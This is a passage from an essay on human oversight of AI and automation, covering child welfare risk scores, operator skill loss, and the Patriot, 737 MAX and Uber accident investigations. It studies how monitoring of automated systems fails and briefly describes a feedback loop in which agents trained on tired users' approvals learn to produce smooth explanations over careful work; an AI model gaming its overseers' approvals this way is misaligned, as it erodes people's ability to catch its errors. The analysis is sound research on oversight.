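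Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, so they rejected mistaken labels only about 1.3 times as often as labels in general. By the earlier threshold formula, that ratio would be far too low for rejections to improve a highly accurate system. But the comparison treats the corrected score as the right answer, and a worker could have good reasons to reject a correctly calculated score, such as what the caller had said.

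Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers offered services to the family in more than half of the underestimated cases that were investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases. These offers are stronger evidence than agreement with the corrected score, because the social workers had visited the families.

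The tool gave no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could hear the allegations and look up the family's records, which correctly showed the history the tool was missing. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Some may have reached a sound decision from better information without noticing that a score was wrong. Either way, they avoided the tool's errors without knowing the reasons for its scores, which counts against the claim that only those reasons can reveal a mistake.

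If the screen had included an explanation such as "previous referrals: 0" for a family with a long history, a worker might have spotted the fault at once. De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider it possible that workers would have trusted this summary and stopped consulting the original records. Past data can't show which outcome is more likely. The accidental fault did provide evidence that the county could not ethically have gathered by giving some workers wrong scores on purpose.

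Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, watched and interviewed workers at the agency to find out how they used the score. The workers knew a good deal about what the tool left out, such as the circumstances behind an allegation. They also understood that the score estimates whether a child will be reported again or removed from home in the future, while call workers also have to judge whether the child is safe now. They knew much less about how the model combined its inputs, and relied on their own beliefs about its strengths and weaknesses.

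Feature attribution doesn't show what a score predicts. A worker who doesn't know what it predicts might take a high score to mean immediate danger, much as a hospital could have mistaken the asthmatic patients' low death rate for a low need for care. Kawakami and colleagues also found that organisational pressures and incentives affected how far workers relied on the score. In later design interviews, twelve of the county's call screeners and supervisors welcomed ideas that would give them more understanding, control and feedback, although they didn't always use these terms as the research literature does.

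GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that workers' decisions had smaller racial disparities than decisions based on the score alone would have had. One worker explained that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change disparities. The two findings are compatible because the first compares workers who had the tool with the tool alone, while the second compares workers before and after the tool was introduced. Neither shows whether the decisions were right for the individual children.

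### An algorithm that staff could understand and overruled

Timothy DeStefano, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues ran a field experiment, which gives firmer evidence of cause than observation alone, at a multinational fashion company. Employees decided how many of each product to send to each shop. They received recommendations from an interpretable algorithm for some decisions and an uninterpretable one for others. The two algorithms performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain about demand, they followed the uninterpretable algorithm more often and made better decisions with it.

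The researchers then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees to find out why. They concluded that employees who could see how an algorithm worked engaged in "overconfident troubleshooting". For example, an employee might see that a recommendation relied on recent sales, decide that the algorithm had missed a trend, and change a quantity that was already about right. Rozenblit and Keil's illusion of explanatory depth could produce the same behaviour.

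Employees couldn't troubleshoot the uninterpretable algorithm in this way, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it, which DeStefano et al. call "social proofing". Employees may therefore have followed the algorithm because they trusted those colleagues, not because its workings were hidden. The interviews support both explanations but don't show how much each contributed. A further experiment could involve colleagues equally in developing both algorithms.

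Giving people understandable reasons for a model's recommendations does not automatically improve their decisions. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting a large mistake. At the fashion company, people with an interpretable algorithm were too quick to correct sound recommendations. In both cases, seeing how the model worked did not help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

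This result is weaker evidence against explanations where oversight is the main purpose. The employees did better with the uninterpretable algorithm because they deferred to it, and a company that wants only deference could automate the decision. A missed case of sepsis also does more harm than a few surplus handbags. Before adopting an uninterpretable algorithm because of this result, a hospital would need to know what its staff do when the recommendation is badly wrong.

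### When oversight becomes a chore

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months. Besides teaching statistics, the tutors had to review conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

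The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it had any effect. Their doubts were justified. Their comments changed the assistant only once, in week nine, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". An explanation of the assistant's answers would not have given the tutors any more influence over those answers.

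The tutors also had no agreed standard for what counted as a fault. One noticed having treated something as a fault in one conversation and its opposite as a fault in another. Faas and colleagues point out that no interface can fix this, because someone has to decide how much help an assistant should give a student. Factory inspectors need a similar decision about which scratches count as defects, which a heatmap can't provide.

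In week nine the researchers also added features to the interface, including a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review and a page where they could share interesting ones with each other. Tutors liked both, and seven of the eight then reported a greater sense of mastery. But the researchers introduced these features together with the revised assistant and had no comparison group, so they can't say which change helped. The study is good evidence about what can make oversight tedious, but it can't show how much tedium harms oversight because the researchers didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found.

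### Skill after months of use

An operator's ability to oversee an AI may change as they use it. The trial with software engineers tested learning within a single session, but experienced operators might also lose existing skills over months of use.

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied radiotherapy specialists at an American hospital system during the first year in which staff used an AI to plan cancer treatments. The AI proposed how to aim radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and a specialist reviewed and adjusted the plan. The researchers worked with 42 people through interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

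The system succeeded by the hospital's measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But one specialist who used to draw up three or four alternatives by hand often stopped at one or two, and a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower at doing the work by hand. A few tried planning by hand in a workshop and took longer than they used to.

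These reports are a reason for concern, but they don't measure how much skill people lost. The workshop exercise was informal and involved only a few people, and nobody had timed them on the same cases a year earlier. The hospital also had no comparable group working without AI. People who know that researchers are interested in skill loss may also be more likely to notice it.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) cites this as a documented loss of skill. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not assign AI at random, and patients and workloads may also have changed between the two periods.

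After the cancer specialists raised concerns, Ehsan et al. added a display showing what the specialists' colleagues had decided in similar cases, and why. It could include facts the AI had no access to, such as a visa deadline that limited when a foreign patient could have treatment. Participants said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI helped them recognise its limits and question their own quick approvals. The display explained people's decisions rather than the model's, which suited a field where several plans may be equally valid. Whether it led to better plans or preserved anyone's skill remains untested.

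Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the danger is greater with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because someone who mostly approves an agent's actions gets less practice at the task and gradually loses track of what is happening, which makes the rare serious error harder to catch. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations over careful work.

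This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from short studies or older kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly people who oversee agents lose skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that explanations are necessary, but point out that using them takes attention and expertise that long use of the AI may erode.

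Mitchell and colleagues want employers to change the work as well as the software. Operators would regularly do the task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. Nobody who gains from approving an AI's output would oversee it, and employers would stop rewarding volume alone. Employers could also track whether reviews are getting shorter while approval rates stay the same, although they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data against staff. For this reason, the researchers at the cancer hospital did not give management the records of who had overruled the AI.

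Some of the cancer specialists had already started practising their skills on their own initiative. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another had colleagues bet a coffee on what the AI would propose. When a specialist at a workshop called for regular manual practice, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Making such practice official would use up some of the time the AI saves.

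## Accidents in which operators did not understand the automation

The cancer specialists who wanted regular practice without the AI faced a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the rest to a person. That person has little to do until something goes wrong, and then has to take over when the job is hardest, with little recent practice.

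In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied automation surprise among airline pilots. This happens when an aircraft's automation does something the pilots did not expect, often because it has changed mode without their noticing. They then have to work out what it is doing while still flying the aircraft.

When such a surprise ends in an accident, people often blame a lack of explanation, which can mean several things. The operators may not have known what the system was doing at that moment, which a live display could have shown them. They may not have known how it works in general, which training can teach. Or they may have had no time to use either kind of knowledge. Explanations of a single output, the kind most experiments test, are another possible remedy, but they also take time to read.

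Official investigations of three cases help to distinguish these failures. The Uber test car relied on machine learning, while the Patriot missile system and the Boeing 737 MAX used conventional automation, which followed criteria engineers had written.

### The Patriot battery in Kuwait

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Eleven days later, according to The Register (2004), Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot.

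The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Patriot system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. Its identification equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that gave the crew no warning.

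The Patriot system displayed the Tornado to its crew as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an identification reply, got none, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have changed its classification.

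If the screen had added "Flight path matches a missile; no identification reply", the explanation would have been faithful and easy to understand, but it would have fitted a real missile equally well. It could have made the crew hesitate only if they already knew how broad the criteria were. Their training, however, had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms.

Information from outside the battery would probably have helped more. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although a power fault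 might have disabled both signals.

The board thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Ministry of Defence's list of recommendations includes closer coordination of airspace and research into how the Tornado's identification equipment fails. The RAF commander who reviewed them added a check of the signal after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. None of these would let a Patriot crew see the reasons for a classification, but a British board could not redesign an American weapon.

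### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added a function called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that pilots could stop this movement with switches on the control wheel, but that MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

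On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

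The Lion Air pilots felt the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and saw messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. They saw no message that the angle sensors disagreed. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that this message was part of the certified design for every 737 MAX. But the installed software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of the committee said that neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS.

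A different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, and landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain noticed that the stabiliser kept moving without any input from the crew, treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency, and cut the power to it with two switches. A few minutes later he restored the power, the problem returned almost at once, and he cut the power again. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight, with the control column shaking for about 96 minutes. In his report to the airline, the captain blamed a different function, the speed trim system.

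This flight is good evidence that pilots could stop MCAS without knowing that it existed. But the captain's incomplete understanding did harm after he landed. KNKT found that he recorded the disagreeing speed and altitude readings in the maintenance log, but not the shaking column or his use of the cutout switches. An engineer flushed part of the system that measures air pressure, tested it and released the aircraft. If the missing message had appeared, the crew would most likely have recorded it, and the repair procedure would have included checking the sensor values. An explanation might therefore have helped the engineer, who wasn't trying to control an aircraft at the time, more than the pilots.

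The next morning's crew had no third pilot. The captain asked the first officer to perform the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer didn't, and took about four minutes to find the printed checklist. The checklist required comparing speeds in stable flight, which the repeated nose-down movements made impossible. After the captain handed over control, the first officer did not counter MCAS strongly enough. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in The Independent, conclude that the lack of information about MCAS made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure.

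Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the stabiliser's movement and respond correctly. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS. The test pilots therefore did not have to handle the shaking control column and other warnings that the reading would also have caused. The NTSB adds that pilots have fewer opportunities to practise emergency skills than the skills they use on normal flights, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

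The Ethiopian crew was more likely to know what to do. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew used the switches, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. According to KNKT, they found that adjusting the stabiliser manually did not work. Flight data from about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the switches were on again, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. These preliminary findings suggest that knowing the procedure was not enough once the aircraft was badly out of trim.

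The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when making assumptions about how pilots will respond, and it wanted better methods for testing those assumptions. It also asked for diagnostic tools that make clear to pilots which failure matters most. The NTSB emphasized showing pilots the most urgent action rather than explaining why the software acted.

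Boeing changed MCAS and updated its manuals and training. According to the company, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never pushes so hard that a pilot can't override it with the control column.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at about 44 miles an hour approached a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car hit and killed her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her.

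| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
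| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It tracked the woman for more than five seconds but kept reclassifying her, so it did not determine that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's automated driving system did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. She received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. Until then, her tablet showed only the route and the car's movement.

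The operator could have seen the pedestrian by looking at the road, which was lit and gave her a clear view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to avoid the crash. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone, which records show was streaming a television programme.

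If Uber had shown the changing classifications on the tablet, the operator would have had to look away from the road to read them, and "vehicle, unknown, vehicle, bicycle" is less informative than the sight of a person with a bicycle. A sound whenever the labels kept changing might have made her look up about three seconds before impact. The sound's value would depend on how often labels also changed on harmless trips, since operators soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

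The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had arranged for both to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly to prevent radar interference. In Volvo's simulations with these systems on, the warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

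The NTSB ruled out the operator's knowledge of the system as a factor. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The agency attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. It also noted that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, and that Arizona require companies to explain, before testing, how they would deal with inattentive operators. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions.

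### What a better explanation could have repaired

| | What operators knew about the system's current behaviour | What they knew about how it worked | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | The classification, but not how loosely the Tornado fitted it | They had learned to trust it, but not to spot false alarms | About a minute |
| 737 MAX | The nose kept going down, but no message gave the cause | Nothing about MCAS on the Lion Air flights; more by the Ethiopian flight | Minutes, with several alarms at once |
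| Uber car | Nothing about the pedestrian | Enough, according to the NTSB | Two to four seconds, if watching the road |

The 737 MAX crashes are the strongest case for explaining a single output. A message such as "Automatic nose-down trim: left angle sensor high, right sensor normal" would have linked the alarms to one cause, and pilots could have checked it against the view outside and the other instruments. They would still have needed to know which switches to use. Training on false alarms would probably have helped the Patriot crew more than an explanation, because it could have taught them that a classification may change within a minute. In Tempe, no explanation would have helped because the operator wasn't looking, and an attentive operator would not have needed one.

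Of these remedies, only training takes no time during the emergency, although people forget what they do not practise. Operators can read a live display at a glance, but a reasoned explanation takes longer. An engineer deciding about a pump usually has more time than any of these operators had, so the Tempe accident is weak evidence that explanations would be useless in a factory.

Investigators study these cases because they ended badly, so their reports cannot show how often people safely follow automation they do not understand, or whether accidents are rarer when people understand the system. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. KNKT reproduces a Boeing list of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the control column shook to warn of a stall. On 29 of them, the crew turned back, diverted or continued to their destination. The other crew's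 decision is unknown. The list omits the Lion Air crash, so it cannot be used to calculate an accident rate either.

Finding that operators lacked an explanation does not prove that this was the main problem. Antara's *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* reports that the head of the Indonesian committee named nine contributing factors and said that avoiding any one of them might have prevented the crash. Either telling pilots about MCAS or properly testing the replacement sensor might have saved the aircraft.

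### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The idea fits the three cases unevenly. The Register quotes an account of the Tornado's loss that mentions "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", but the Ministry of Defence describes the crew as fully trained and lists faults in the criteria, procedures and equipment. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also avoided blaming the crew and found that they had followed existing procedures. The Lion Air case is closer to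 what Elish describes, because Boeing's safety assessment depended on the pilots correcting a function that nobody had told them about.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. The operator had some control, since she could have braked if she had been watching. Though at fault, she may have taken more than her share of the blame, because Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, had removed the second operator about five months earlier, and rarely checked the videos that could have revealed phone use.

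Better explanations could make this worse if they arrive too late to use. European law requires that overseers have the means to intervene, but a company could wrongly assume that displaying more information is enough to provide them. If Uber had displayed every change of classification on the tablet, its records would have shown that the operator had the information, even though she would have had to take her eyes off the road to read it.
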